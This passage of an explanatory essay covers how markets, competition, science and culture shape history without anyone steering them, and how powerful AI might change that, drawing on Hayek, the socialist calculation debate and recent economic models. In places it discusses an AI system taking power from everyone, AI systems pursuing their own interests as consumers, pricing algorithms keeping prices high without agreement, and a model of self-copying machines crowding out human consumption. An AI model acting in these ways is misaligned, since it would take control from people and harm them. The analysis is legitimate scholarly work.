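# Undirected forces in the long-run future: markets, competition, science, institutions and culture after powerful AI

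## How history can be shaped by forces that nobody steers

An undirected force is a pattern or process that shapes history on a large scale without anyone choosing its long-run effects. Markets are the usual example. Millions of people buy and sell for their own reasons, and their trades together make cities grow, villages empty, and industries appear and vanish, though hardly any of these people intended such results. Competition between states, scientific discovery, inherited laws and the spread of ideas work in a similar way. People act on purpose within all of these forces, and deliberately founded some of them, but no person or group chooses where they lead over a century or more.

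Social theorists have written about such forces since the eighteenth century. A newer question is whether anyone could control them. In their essay *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue that some agent or coalition may one day steer well enough to decide which new forces arise, and that AI could make this happen sooner.

The argument starts with how someone would explain the world at three points in the past. Ten billion years ago, galaxies were forming and supernovas were making heavy metals, so the explanation would be about physics. Ten million years ago, it would be about biological evolution, which had produced plants, mammals and early hominids. Ten thousand years ago, when people were establishing agriculture, much of it would be about culture and the spread of ideas. Each force gave rise to the next without any intent. Biological evolution began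 after physical processes happened to produce molecules that copied themselves. Cultural evolution began after biological evolution happened to produce a species whose members could learn a great deal from one another.

### What it means for one force to take over from another

When Cotton-Barratt and Douglas write that a later force "takes over", they mean that it makes up more of the best explanation of what is going on, not that the earlier force ends. A farmer's body still obeys the laws of physics, for example, and the farmer's genes still face selection. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas sketch a graph of each force's share of the explanation over time. The explanations they have in mind are those of "big history", the study of the past from the early universe onward for patterns that drive the growth of further complexity.

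Physics does not necessarily give the best causal explanation of an event, even if a complete description of the particles would in principle predict it. Erik Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the position of every particle in the room could predict the reading, but the room's temperature is a better answer to the question of what caused it, because countless other arrangements of the particles would have given the same reading.

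Hoel makes this precise using two quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect happens without it. Suppose a toy room has eight equally likely particle arrangements, of which four produce a reading of 20°C and four produce 21°C. Any one of the first four guarantees a reading of 20°C, so its sufficiency is 1. But if that arrangement had not occurred, three of the other seven would have given the same reading, so its necessity is only 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. If we instead describe the room by its temperature alone, a temperature of 20°C guarantees the reading and nothing else produces it, so sufficiency and necessity both equal 1.

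Hoel applies the method to small abstract systems, such as a chain of eight states, and nobody has a comparable table of probabilities for world history. His work supports the modest claim that a description in terms of evolution or culture can hold causal information that a description in terms of particles loses. That is enough to make it reasonable to talk of "taking over", but not to determine how large a share to give each force.

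For the step from genes to culture, two researchers have proposed something closer to a measurement. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, define an index for any human trait:

T = C / (C + G)

Here C is the proportion of the variation in that trait between people that culture explains, and G is the proportion that genes explain. T is 0 for a purely genetic trait and 1 for a purely cultural one, and the two researchers expect it to rise over time because culture can change faster than genes. The rate at which a trait changes depends on how faithfully people inherit it, multiplied by how strongly selection favours some versions over others, divided by the length of a generation. A human genetic generation takes a decade or two. A cultural generation lasts as long as it takes to learn something and pass it on, which can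 be seconds. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also say that speed is a large part of why culture overtook biology.

Waring and Wood later published the theory in *BioScience*, and the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives eyeglasses and caesarean sections as examples. Both solve problems that natural selection would otherwise have acted on slowly and painfully. The matter is not settled, and an earlier review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021), contrasts the idea that culture steers human evolution with the rival view that genes hold culture "on a leash".

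The index also has a weakness that matters here. It counts differences between people. If everyone in a population cooks their food, cooking explains none of the differences between them, however much it has changed their lives. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, rejects measures based on variation for reasons of this kind, and defines the strength of a cause by the difference it makes:

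strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is an alternative to it, W is the background conditions, and E is the size or probability of the effect. Under this definition, a cause's strength depends on the alternative, the background conditions, and exactly what one wants to explain.

One of his illustrations is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when someone asked why he robbed a bank, answered that banks are where the money is. That explains why he robbed a bank rather than a shop, but not why he robbed anything. A second case is closer to the subject of undirected forces. A hypothetical government has 30 possible policies, 5 of them radical, and the threat of capitalists withdrawing their investment rules out the radical ones. A minister then picks one of the remaining 25. The economic structure explains why the government did not adopt a radical policy,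 while the minister's choice explains why it adopted this conventional policy rather than another.

The same thing happens to the snapshots in *The Choice Transition*. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas remark that it makes little sense to explain dinosaurs in terms of physics. That is right for explaining why dinosaurs had the bodies they did, but a good explanation of why most of them died out 66 million years ago has to mention an asteroid.

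The relative strength of causes also depends on the time span. Northcott supposes, for the sake of argument, that rising middle-class wealth causes a belief in political rights, which causes democratic reform. Over a few years, the belief is the stronger cause, because a change in it would quickly change the prospects for reform, while a change in wealth would take longer to have an effect. Over a long period, wealth is the stronger cause, because a change in belief would not last without wealth to support it. The forces that matter most in the long run are therefore likely to differ from those that newspapers emphasize.

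A further problem for the graph is that the strengths of the causes need not add up to the whole. Northcott illustrates this with invented figures for three causes of the Nazi rise to power. With mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism all present, the probability of a Nazi government is 0.8. Without unemployment it falls to 0.1, so the strength of unemployment is the difference, 0.7. By the same method, the strength of Hitler's charisma is 0.6 and that of anti-Semitism is 0.5. The three strengths sum to 1.8, more than twice the probability they are supposed to explain. We should expect this when causes work only in combination, as most historical forces do.

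A chart that divides 100 per cent among the forces can only be a loose picture, but we can still compare them if we first settle which question we are asking. For the long-run future, a suitable question is why the world ended up with these large-scale forces and not others. Over the last ten thousand years, culture and its products explain far more of the outcome than changes in human genes do, and deliberate long-range planning has so far explained little of it.

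### Why nobody steers yet

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas define deliberate steering as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences that is farsighted enough to anticipate how future forces will interact. Building a bridge is purposeful but does not meet this definition, and neither does winning an election if the winner has no idea what the victory will lead to.

Forces that nobody steers differ in how well they can adapt and look ahead. Geological and astrophysical processes cannot adapt. Natural selection can look purposeful because it keeps favouring whatever reproduces best, but it works in small steps and cannot favour a change that is harmful now because it will help later. Minds can predict and plan, but early humans planned only locally. People made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria, and followed taboos without knowing what the taboos protected them from. By copying what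 seemed to work, they carried cultural evolution forward without knowing it existed.

People now plan on a much larger scale. They have eradicated smallpox and put astronauts on the moon. But the modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and changing climate, does not look much like what people in the 1870s would have wanted for their great-great-grandchildren. The essay describes three barriers between human wishes and the long-run course of events.

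Forces that nobody steers can shape history for three reasons. First, people have a limited understanding of how their actions will play out over generations. Second, many people care mostly about the near future, so long-run outcomes result from interactions between systems built for short-run goals. Third, even people who understand a problem and care about it may fail to act together, because of conflict, politics, market failures, or the capture of regulators by the industries they regulate.

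The first two barriers have a well-known precedent in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 paper in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody expected. He listed five sources. The first two were ignorance and error, and the third was the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone may want the immediate result so badly that they give no thought to later ones. The others were basic values, which can demand an act whatever follows from it, and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. A failure to coordinate is a different problem, which better forecasting alone would not solve. Two countries in an arms race may both foresee exactly where it leads and continue anyway, because neither can trust the other to stop.

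None of the barriers is absolute. People have some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some ability to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's examples of people using these abilities include the framing of the US constitution, the work to abolish slavery, the rise of communism, the founding of the United Nations and the creation of the internet. They judge that several of these efforts had real success, that the number and skill of the supporters only partly explain which ones did, and that all of them had important unexpected consequences, which played out over decades or longer. Their judgement is based on a handful of famous cases, not a count of successes and failures, but it fits those cases well. For example, the internet changed how elections work, which the drafters of its early protocols were not trying to do.

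### Three kinds of undirected force

Planning may explain only part of the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas roughly sort the other possible explanations into three groups.

Some forces began as choices and are now hard to change. Legal systems rest on old frameworks and precedents, and judges apply them to circumstances that the people who wrote them never imagined. Political institutions set the incentives of the people who would have to reform them. People set up corporations, often to make a profit, and the incentive to get people to do profitable things outlasts any founder.

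Other forces emerge from many people interacting, without anyone ever choosing them. The essay's example for markets is factory farming. Many people like to eat meat, and markets respond with a system of production that many of the same people find repugnant. Competitive dynamics are another such force. In arms races and the overuse of common resources, each participant acts sensibly and all of them end up worse off. A third is cultural evolution, in which beliefs spread partly because they are good at spreading.

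Natural constraints make up the last group. People need food and physical comfort, and other planets are far away and hard to reach. Nobody decided which technologies would be feasible, and so far these include solar panels but not cost-effective fusion reactors.

The groups overlap, as the two authors admit. A company, for example, is a chosen institution that operates in an unchosen market. The grouping is still useful because it separates different obstacles to control. Repealing an old law takes enough agreement and votes. Ending an arms race requires changing what each side gains by continuing. Neither approach can change the distance to Mars, so planners can at most learn that constraint early and work within it.

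### Ferguson and Hayek on order without design

The idea of emergent forces has the longest history. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish Enlightenment philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon establishments which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his account, the first person to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, nor did the first to follow a leader see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination. Ferguson also thought that people overrate founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus, whom legend credits with the governments of Rome and Sparta. In his view, such men probably led populations that were already disposed to those institutions, and took the credit for practices already in use.

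Ferguson overstated the point when he wrote that "No constitution is formed by concert", since delegates in Philadelphia drafted one together twenty years after his book appeared. The American case does not overturn his point, however, because the delegates borrowed heavily from English and colonial practice and could not foresee most of the effects their text would have.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964, reprinted in 1981), turned Ferguson's remark into a theory. He distinguished an organization, which somebody arranges according to a plan, from a spontaneous order, which forms when many separate elements follow certain rules in response to their own surroundings. Language, money and much of law are spontaneous orders. So is the market, where people respond to events they do not directly know about. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*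 (1967), Hayek argued that this is hard to see because European thought inherited from the Greeks a mistaken division of everything into the natural and the artificial, which leaves no place for things that people made without meaning to.

Hayek argued that an undirected force can be good. A market, for example, draws on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner has. He thought that anyone who did manage to plan a whole society would make it depend on a single mind, and that both the society and the mind would soon become primitive. Calling a force undirected therefore doesn't imply that it is good or bad, and the case for steering it has to rest on its effects.

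Hayek also compared shaping a society to making a crystal. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but can create the conditions under which it forms. The chemist then decides only the general character of the crystal, not where any given molecule ends up. Hayek thought law was the chief tool for shaping societies in this way, although he expected better laws to come more from piecemeal experiment than from redesign. This is an argument against central planning but not against all steering, because someone who controlled only the general character of the forces at work would already control a great deal.

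### The choice transition

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas have this limited kind of control in mind when they describe the choice transition, the change after which deliberate steering decides which new forces may gain large influence. After the transition, whoever is steering must have enough control over outside forces to keep their position. They must also have some understanding and control of the forces that arise among themselves, since internal politics can bring down a ruling coalition as easily as a rival can. Like the Industrial Revolution, the transition would be a process with no exact date, and people living through its early phases might not know it was happening.

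A group could steer history without being omnipotent. It could decide which social forces take hold and still be unable to cure some diseases or leave the solar system. The paper suggests that a robust enough ideology might in principle have done this in a pre-industrial civilization, if its followers understood people well enough, even while harvests still depended on the weather.

Many people with different preferences could complete a choice transition together if they were good at foreseeing disruptive developments and could agree to prevent them. They could still disagree about most things and make most decisions individually. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate would qualify. A choice transition therefore differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world with one decision-making body at the top. A singleton might have no preferences about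 the distant future and so never steer towards one, and a society could complete a choice transition with some of its internal coordination problems unsolved.

New forces could also still appear. The difference is that those in control would have understood and accepted them before they grew large.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claim that a choice transition would probably be permanent, because a force that chooses its own successors can reject any that would replace it. Their best guess is that some agent or group is very likely to complete one eventually. They do not claim that the result would be good. An immortal dictator could complete a choice transition, and so could an AI system that had taken power from everyone. They cite C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that a generation able to make its descendants into whatever it pleased would leave them weaker, however wonderful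 their machines.

That guess rests on an argument rather than a track record, and the argument has a weakness. Elias Schmied, in a comment on the essay, points out that nearly all the earlier forces, apart from the physical ones, can be seen as increasingly sophisticated forms of Darwinian competition rather than a random series. Lasting control would then mean controlling competition everywhere and forever, including within the steering group's own decisions. Schmied thinks this is hard but perhaps not impossible.

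The prospect of powerful AI makes all this more than speculation about the far future. Powerful AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all human work as well and as cheaply as people. It could weaken each of the barriers to steering, or it could make competition so fierce that nobody has room to steer, and automated research could bring about either outcome quickly. It would also alter the forces themselves, because markets, states and cultures have always depended on people who work for wages, obey or disobey orders, and copy their neighbours. When machines can do those things, whatever kept a given force going may weaken or grow stronger, whether or not anyone completes a choice transition.

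## Markets: what prices do and whether powerful AI would still need them

Economists have argued for a century about whether anything could replace markets. Through prices, a market moves goods between people who never meet. Over decades, prices also change what a society makes, where people live and how they treat animals.

### How a price carries information

The standard illustration comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose tin becomes scarcer, because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Buyers compete for what is left, and the price rises. A company that makes food cans now has a reason to use thinner plating or switch to another metal, and so does every other user who can do this cheaply. Users who can't manage without tin pay more. Some demand moves to, say, aluminium, whose price then rises, and its users start to economize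 as well.

Hayek thought it very significant that the can maker does not need to know whether tin is scarce because a mine has closed or because a new industry has opened. The price alone is enough to get thousands of strangers to save tin, roughly where saving it costs least. Hayek's followers call the scattered information behind such a price "local knowledge", although Econlib's *Russ and Pete’s Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* points out that he never used the phrase.

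If the price stays high, investors also open new mines, workers move to them, and a town grows up without anyone having planned it. If the price later collapses, the town empties, which nobody planned either.

### Factory farming, an outcome that many buyers reject

According to De Schutter (2017), food production in rich countries became steadily more industrial from the 1930s as producers sought economies of scale and ways to use less labour. When shoppers compare packs of pork, they generally see the prices but very little about the pigs. A farmer who keeps pigs indoors and close together can produce pork more cheaply, so shops can sell it for less, and most shoppers buy it. Other farmers then generally have to copy the method, find customers who will pay extra, or give up. The next section discusses this selection among firms. Processing companies build their plants around uniform animals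 and contract farmers to supply them.

Meat from better-kept animals becomes a speciality, sold in small volumes to affluent customers. It can therefore sell for two or three times as much, even though better conditions raise production costs only moderately. As a result, later shoppers face a larger price gap than earlier ones did.

Many of the people who buy this meat object to how farms produce it. *Longtermism and animal farming trajectories* cites a poll in which 49 per cent of Americans supported a ban on factory farming and 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses. But support depends heavily on how the question is asked. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked about making slaughterhouses illegal, it found 20 and 16 per cent support in two similar studies, and 8 per cent among people who knew they would have to explain their answer. These polls therefore don't show that most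 buyers would vote to end the system.

Even a shopper who would vote for a ban may buy the cheap pack, since one purchase makes almost no difference to how farms operate. Pigs can't influence farms through purchases at all. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, a paper about software companies, that the price system gathers scattered knowledge about scarcity but nothing similar gathers knowledge that bears on ethics. This seems to apply to farms too. A worker who sees how the hens are doing can't inform a million shoppers the way prices inform a million users of tin about a shortage, although a label on the packet helps a little.

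Markets do a useful job, but they also produce results that nobody planned. If something else did the job better, people might stop relying on markets, which would remove one cause of factory farming. Economists long disputed whether anything else could do the job, in what is now known as the socialist calculation debate.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 by arguing that planners in a socialist economy could not work out how to produce things efficiently. For example, a government that owns every mine and factory might want to bring water to a city, either by building a concrete aqueduct or by pumping the water through steel pipes. The two plans use different amounts of cement, steel, fuel and labour, and the practical way to compare them is to add up their costs in money. But if the government owns all the steel and cement, nobody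 trades them, so they have no market prices from which to calculate those costs.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners do need prices, but not markets for factories and machines. A planning board could announce a price for steel, raise it if steel ran short, and lower it if steel piled up in warehouses. Factory managers would treat the announced prices as given when making decisions. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, observes that this was already an algorithm: look for shortages, update prices, let the factories react, and repeat.

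Hayek's 1945 essay changed the focus of the argument. He granted that someone who had all the data would face only a mathematical problem, and that economists had already worked out the conditions its solution must satisfy. An efficient plan leaves no swap of resources that would make both sides better off. For example, suppose a bakery would need two litres of fuel to make up for losing an hour of labour, and a laundry would need four. Moving an hour of labour from the bakery to the laundry in return for three litres of fuel would leave both better off.

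His objection was that nobody ever has all the data. The data are largely what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle, which lorry is about to drive home half empty, or who has surplus stock that could fill a gap. Much of this is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. A good deal of it would also be out of date by the time it reached a planning board.

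### Which of these premises powerful AI removes

Gogoll breaks Hayek's argument into five conditions: the necessary data are spread across many people; much of this knowledge is local and hard to state; circumstances change faster than a central planner can react; prices compress what people need to know; and prices do this only where there are property rights and competition. Powerful AI would affect some of these conditions much more than others.

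Powerful AI changes Hayek's argument most where it concerns tacit knowledge. In 1985, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, and the dough kept baking unevenly. X-rays didn't help. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel, spent months learning how he stretched and twisted the dough, and then worked with the engineers for another year to build that motion into the machine. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, retells this story as an example of how an organization can turn one person's tacit skill into a design that others can reuse. A machine-learning system can also acquire a skill that neither it nor anyone else can explain, but that skill is stored in the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with access can copy them to another machine in moments.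 Hayek could assume that knowledge people can't state has to stay where it is, but that assumption no longer holds for knowledge held by machines.

Better technology can reduce a planner's problems with slow decisions and scattered data. Cameras, sensors and sales records can already show that a lorry is half-empty, and an AI system can act on that information at once. But people also have reasons to misreport. A factory manager who wants an easy target will understate what the factory can make. AI managers might be more honest if developers can reliably control their goals. Powerful AI would also make the economy harder to plan, because it would let everyone else invent products and change their minds faster.

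Mises's premise holds in an altered form. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that planning can be set up as a mathematical problem whose solution assigns a number to each scarce resource. The number measures how much one more unit of the resource would improve the result, and it serves as a price within the calculation. An AI planner would therefore still need something like a price for steel, but it might not need anyone to buy or sell steel. It could also choose to keep markets as tools.

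It is not obvious that AI could supply data that do not exist yet. People often find out what they want by trying things, and no record can contain the demand for a product nobody has thought of. Chatterji and colleagues accept that an all-knowing planner could solve Hayek's problem without markets and make firms obsolete. But they add that dividing scarce resources among many agents with different and unbounded preferences is a hard computing problem even for very advanced systems.

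### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of who decides

Most planning today happens inside companies, where the question of who should decide also arises, on a smaller scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a model of a single organization to ask how powerful AI would shift decisions between the centre and the people on the spot. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, and either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

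In the model, the parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they earn money together and divide it using the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average amount it adds by joining, taken over all the orders in which the group could form. Under this rule, a manager's income depends partly on what the manager could earn alone. A manager who owns the café could still earn money from it if talks with headquarters failed, and so has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes.

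Two numbers then matter. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort that the manager could get without headquarters. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to:

- λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
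- 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better if the managers' reward is also higher under it, which happens when

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager alone could get a fifth of the value, for example, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by supposing that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which the manager can't pass on. Owning both cafés then gives headquarters no extra advantage when it deals with one manager, because the other café is worth nothing without the other manager. Taking ownership away from the managers only weakens their incentive to make an effort, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

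Powerful AI can overturn this result through two channels. One is that it codifies local knowledge. If a system can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens, and the earlier condition applies again. The other is that AI expands how much a centre can process. In a chain of N cafés where headquarters can keep track of only K, central ownership is sure to be better when

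λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow two of them needs λ above 6.2. If AI lets it follow all ten, a λ of 1.25 is enough.

The two economists predict from this that firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less freedom. They find early signs of all three. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of retail sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points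 since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

This evidence fits the model but is a weak test of it. Nearly all of it comes from before powerful AI, and concentration has other causes, such as investors buying up small firms and merging them. A large firm may also leave many decisions to its branches. A more basic reservation about applying this evidence to the future of markets is that a planner for the whole economy would lack the outside check that firms have. Walmart plans for thousands of stores, but it buys its goods at market prices and can tell from a loss that a plan has failed.

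Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves give reasons why some decisions would stay local. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must act on its own, and milliseconds can decide the outcome in trading and combat. Contracts between machines would also be incomplete. Voters may insist on human judges, and competition law can block mergers that would be efficient. They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though the decline may not be steady, since local decisions can work better in turbulent periods.

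### Goldfarb's reply

The same model can also imply decentralization. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, such as about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a local branch does is already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, the café manager may no longer need headquarters. A single restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does.

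Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that only large organizations used to have. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task, and points to the millions of small sellers who get their logistics and payment systems from platforms such as Shopify. He sees no reason to assume that only headquarters will have powerful AI. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, and it had spread faster than computers or the internet did.

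Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge to flow outwards, but reply in effect that central control still prevails when cafés gain a great deal from joint direction. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of λ, which neither side has measured for an economy with powerful AI, and partly about what counts as central. Both sides mention the prospect of a billion-dollar company with one employee, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat as a sign of centralization and Goldfarb as possibly the opposite. A Shopify seller is similarly hard to classify, because the seller chooses what to sell but must accept terms set by the platform's owners.

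Goldfarb also has doubts about using a model of a firm to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right to be wary, because the model assumes that everyone already works for, or with, the same headquarters and that kinds of business, such as cafés, are already known.

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist at all if markets work so well, and why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that both trading and managing have costs, and a firm grows until managing one more activity costs more than buying it from outside. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the traditional limits on firm size come from human traits, because people communicate slowly and most would rather not work. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try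 to design them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organizational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one of a few giants that operate in many industries. But AI agents would also reduce the costs of trading by making it cheaper to find suppliers and write contracts. Whether markets shrink depends on which cost falls further, and there is little evidence on this yet.

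### An experiment that compares a planner with markets

Fernández Salguero's June 2026 study puts planning and markets into the same computer simulation. Each simulated "world" has 150 industries, ten regions, seven groups of people with different needs, and 140 firms. A table A records how much of each product every industry uses up in making its own. If d is the list of final demands, total output x has to satisfy

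x = Ax + d

Suppose that making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel. To deliver 100 tonnes to customers, the industry has to make 125, because making them uses up 25. The planner does this calculation for all industries at once, using estimates of demand that are off by about 3 per cent on average. It then applies capacity limits and prioritises essential goods.

In the simulated market, each firm belongs to an industry and produces more when its margins are good. Over ten rounds, prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where it doesn't. A second version, the "meta-market", smooths prices more strongly and has a larger cushion of extra supply. A separate scoring function, where lower is better, adds up eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, using 25 different sets of weights.

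| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten main worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five held-back worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Average loss, 100 further worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner had the lowest average loss in every world. Fernández Salguero also searched for combinations of shocks, such as cyberattacks and corruption, that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market. Five searches of 18 steps each found none, although a world with tight supply came fairly close.

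Fernández Salguero explains why this doesn't show that planning is better. The program places firms in industries at random and never lets them move or new ones enter. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries have no firm, while the planner sets targets for all 150. The planner uses the table of inputs, but the firms have no access to it and don't have to buy inputs. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so they can never lower its score. The scoring also rewards protecting essential goods, and only the planner has a rule for doing so. In the fuel crisis, the comparison may show little more than that such a rule is useful. Despite the paper's title, the simulation doesn't have several planning centres with overlapping authority, which is what "polycentric" usually means.

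The speed of the calculation does carry over to the debate. In a separate test with 2,600 industries, the computer solved the basic equations in less than a hundredth of a second. Calculating a fixed plan at this level of detail is no longer an obstacle, though a real economy has far more than 2,600 products.

A more serious limit is that the simulation tests allocation but not discovery. Products and the methods of making them are fixed, and innovation appears only as a penalty that grows when conditions are volatile. No firm or planner can invent anything, back a bad idea and learn from it, or find a customer for something new. Hayek argued that an economy has to keep finding out what its data are, so he could accept every number in the table without changing his mind. A better test would have planners and firms search for new products under the same rules. Powerful AI might do well as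 a central searcher, but under real uncertainty it would probably have to back several rival ideas and choose between them based on results, which is already part of what a market does.

### When AI agents do the buying and selling

Suppose that markets survive and AI agents do most of the trading. Hadfield and Koh expect this to remove much of the friction in shopping. An agent could check every seller's price and read every contract. This would bring real markets closer to the textbook ideal, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

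An agent may not know exactly what its owner wants, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing, as people do. The problem is more serious if these errors change prices, because a price might then no longer reflect how much people want something. Hadfield and Koh give conditions under which this won't happen. Each buyer must be small relative to the market, and the errors must be independent and average out to zero. If a million agents each misjudge their owner's taste in coffee in a different way, the price of coffee will still be about right. But if they are copies of one model with a slight bias towards a particular marketplace, their errors won't cancel out. Sellers may also find ways to manipulate the agents.

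Better search does not necessarily make up for such errors. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population but represent their owners slightly wrongly. When enough different traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. In experiments, sellers' pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners, and there is some evidence of this from German petrol stations after 2017. But in another model that Hadfield and Koh discuss, agents' mistakes change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers can end up better off overall.

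Prices could also remain accurate but stop reflecting what people want. Chatterji and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will have interests of their own as consumers. Markets respond to whoever has money to spend, so if AI systems controlled most of the money, prices would guide production towards those systems' goals. Firms and states might then have little need of people, a possibility discussed under institutions.

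### A model in which people end up with nothing

The most extreme version of this worry comes from *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes (2024). In their model, firms use machines and electricity to make goods for people or more machines, and the supply of electricity is fixed. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts on goods for people, and every copy has the same software. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets. In the efficient version of this economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself, and the rest of its output goes to people.

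Then a copying error creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy. If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can keep these machines from spreading. For example, if they sell for nothing, a firm would lose money by letting one make extra copies, so it gives that machine less electricity. But if all machines sell for the same price, the faster copiers spread even though everyone can recognize them. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the faster copiers get as much electricity as the others and gradually replace them.

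The surprising case lies in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine has made, with a random error of at most a in either direction. A normal machine can therefore show a reading of at most 1 + a. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for a machine that makes h copies, where h is slightly more than 1: whenever its reading is above that limit, all its copies perish. On average, the number that survive is still at least

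h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. For h just above 1, this is greater than 1, so the machine's descendants multiply. Suppose, for example, that the error is at most 0.1 and that errors become steadily rarer towards this limit. A machine that makes 1.001 copies gains 0.1 per cent in each generation, and the chance that its reading exposes it is only 0.005 per cent. Its descendants double in number about every 730 generations. More precise readings don't solve the problem, because there is always a smaller deviation that gains more from copying than it loses from exposure.

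In the model, the only stable outcome is that machines use all the electricity to make more machines and human consumption is zero. Each firm does whatever is most profitable at current prices, and no machine is hostile to people or competes with them for work.

How worrying this is depends on the model's assumptions. The proof requires large errors to become vanishingly rare near the limit. If errors were equally likely all the way up to a sharp cut-off, precise readings and harsh enough treatment could stop the faster copiers. Buyers in the model also see only one reading, taken when a machine's parent made it, and keep no family records that would show a line of machines growing too fast. Nobody inspects or repairs the software. There is no government, and people never act together as their consumption falls, even if the fall takes thousands of generations of machines. *The Selfish Machine*,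 replying to a different argument about natural selection among AIs, points out that people with foresight can choose which systems to reproduce and may well choose docile ones.

Ely and Szentes have therefore shown, under fairly strict conditions, a limit on what prices alone can do. People could still prevent the outcome by requiring inspections before anyone copies a machine, or by reserving some electricity for making goods for people. A single firm would have no reason to do either, since it would bear the cost and its competitors would share the benefit.

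## Competition: how selection changes who and what survives

Indoor pig farming displaced outdoor farming because it was cheaper, without anyone deciding that outdoor farming should end. Competition can change habits, societies and even kinds of mind in the same way.

### How selection works

Such changes happen through selection, in which variants that grow or copy faster come to make up more of a population. Selection happens whenever members of a population differ from one another (variation), their successors tend to resemble them (inheritance), and some of the differences affect how fast they grow. Genes meet these conditions, as do many other things. A firm passes on its methods when it opens a branch or a rival imitates it, and copying a computer program reproduces all of it.

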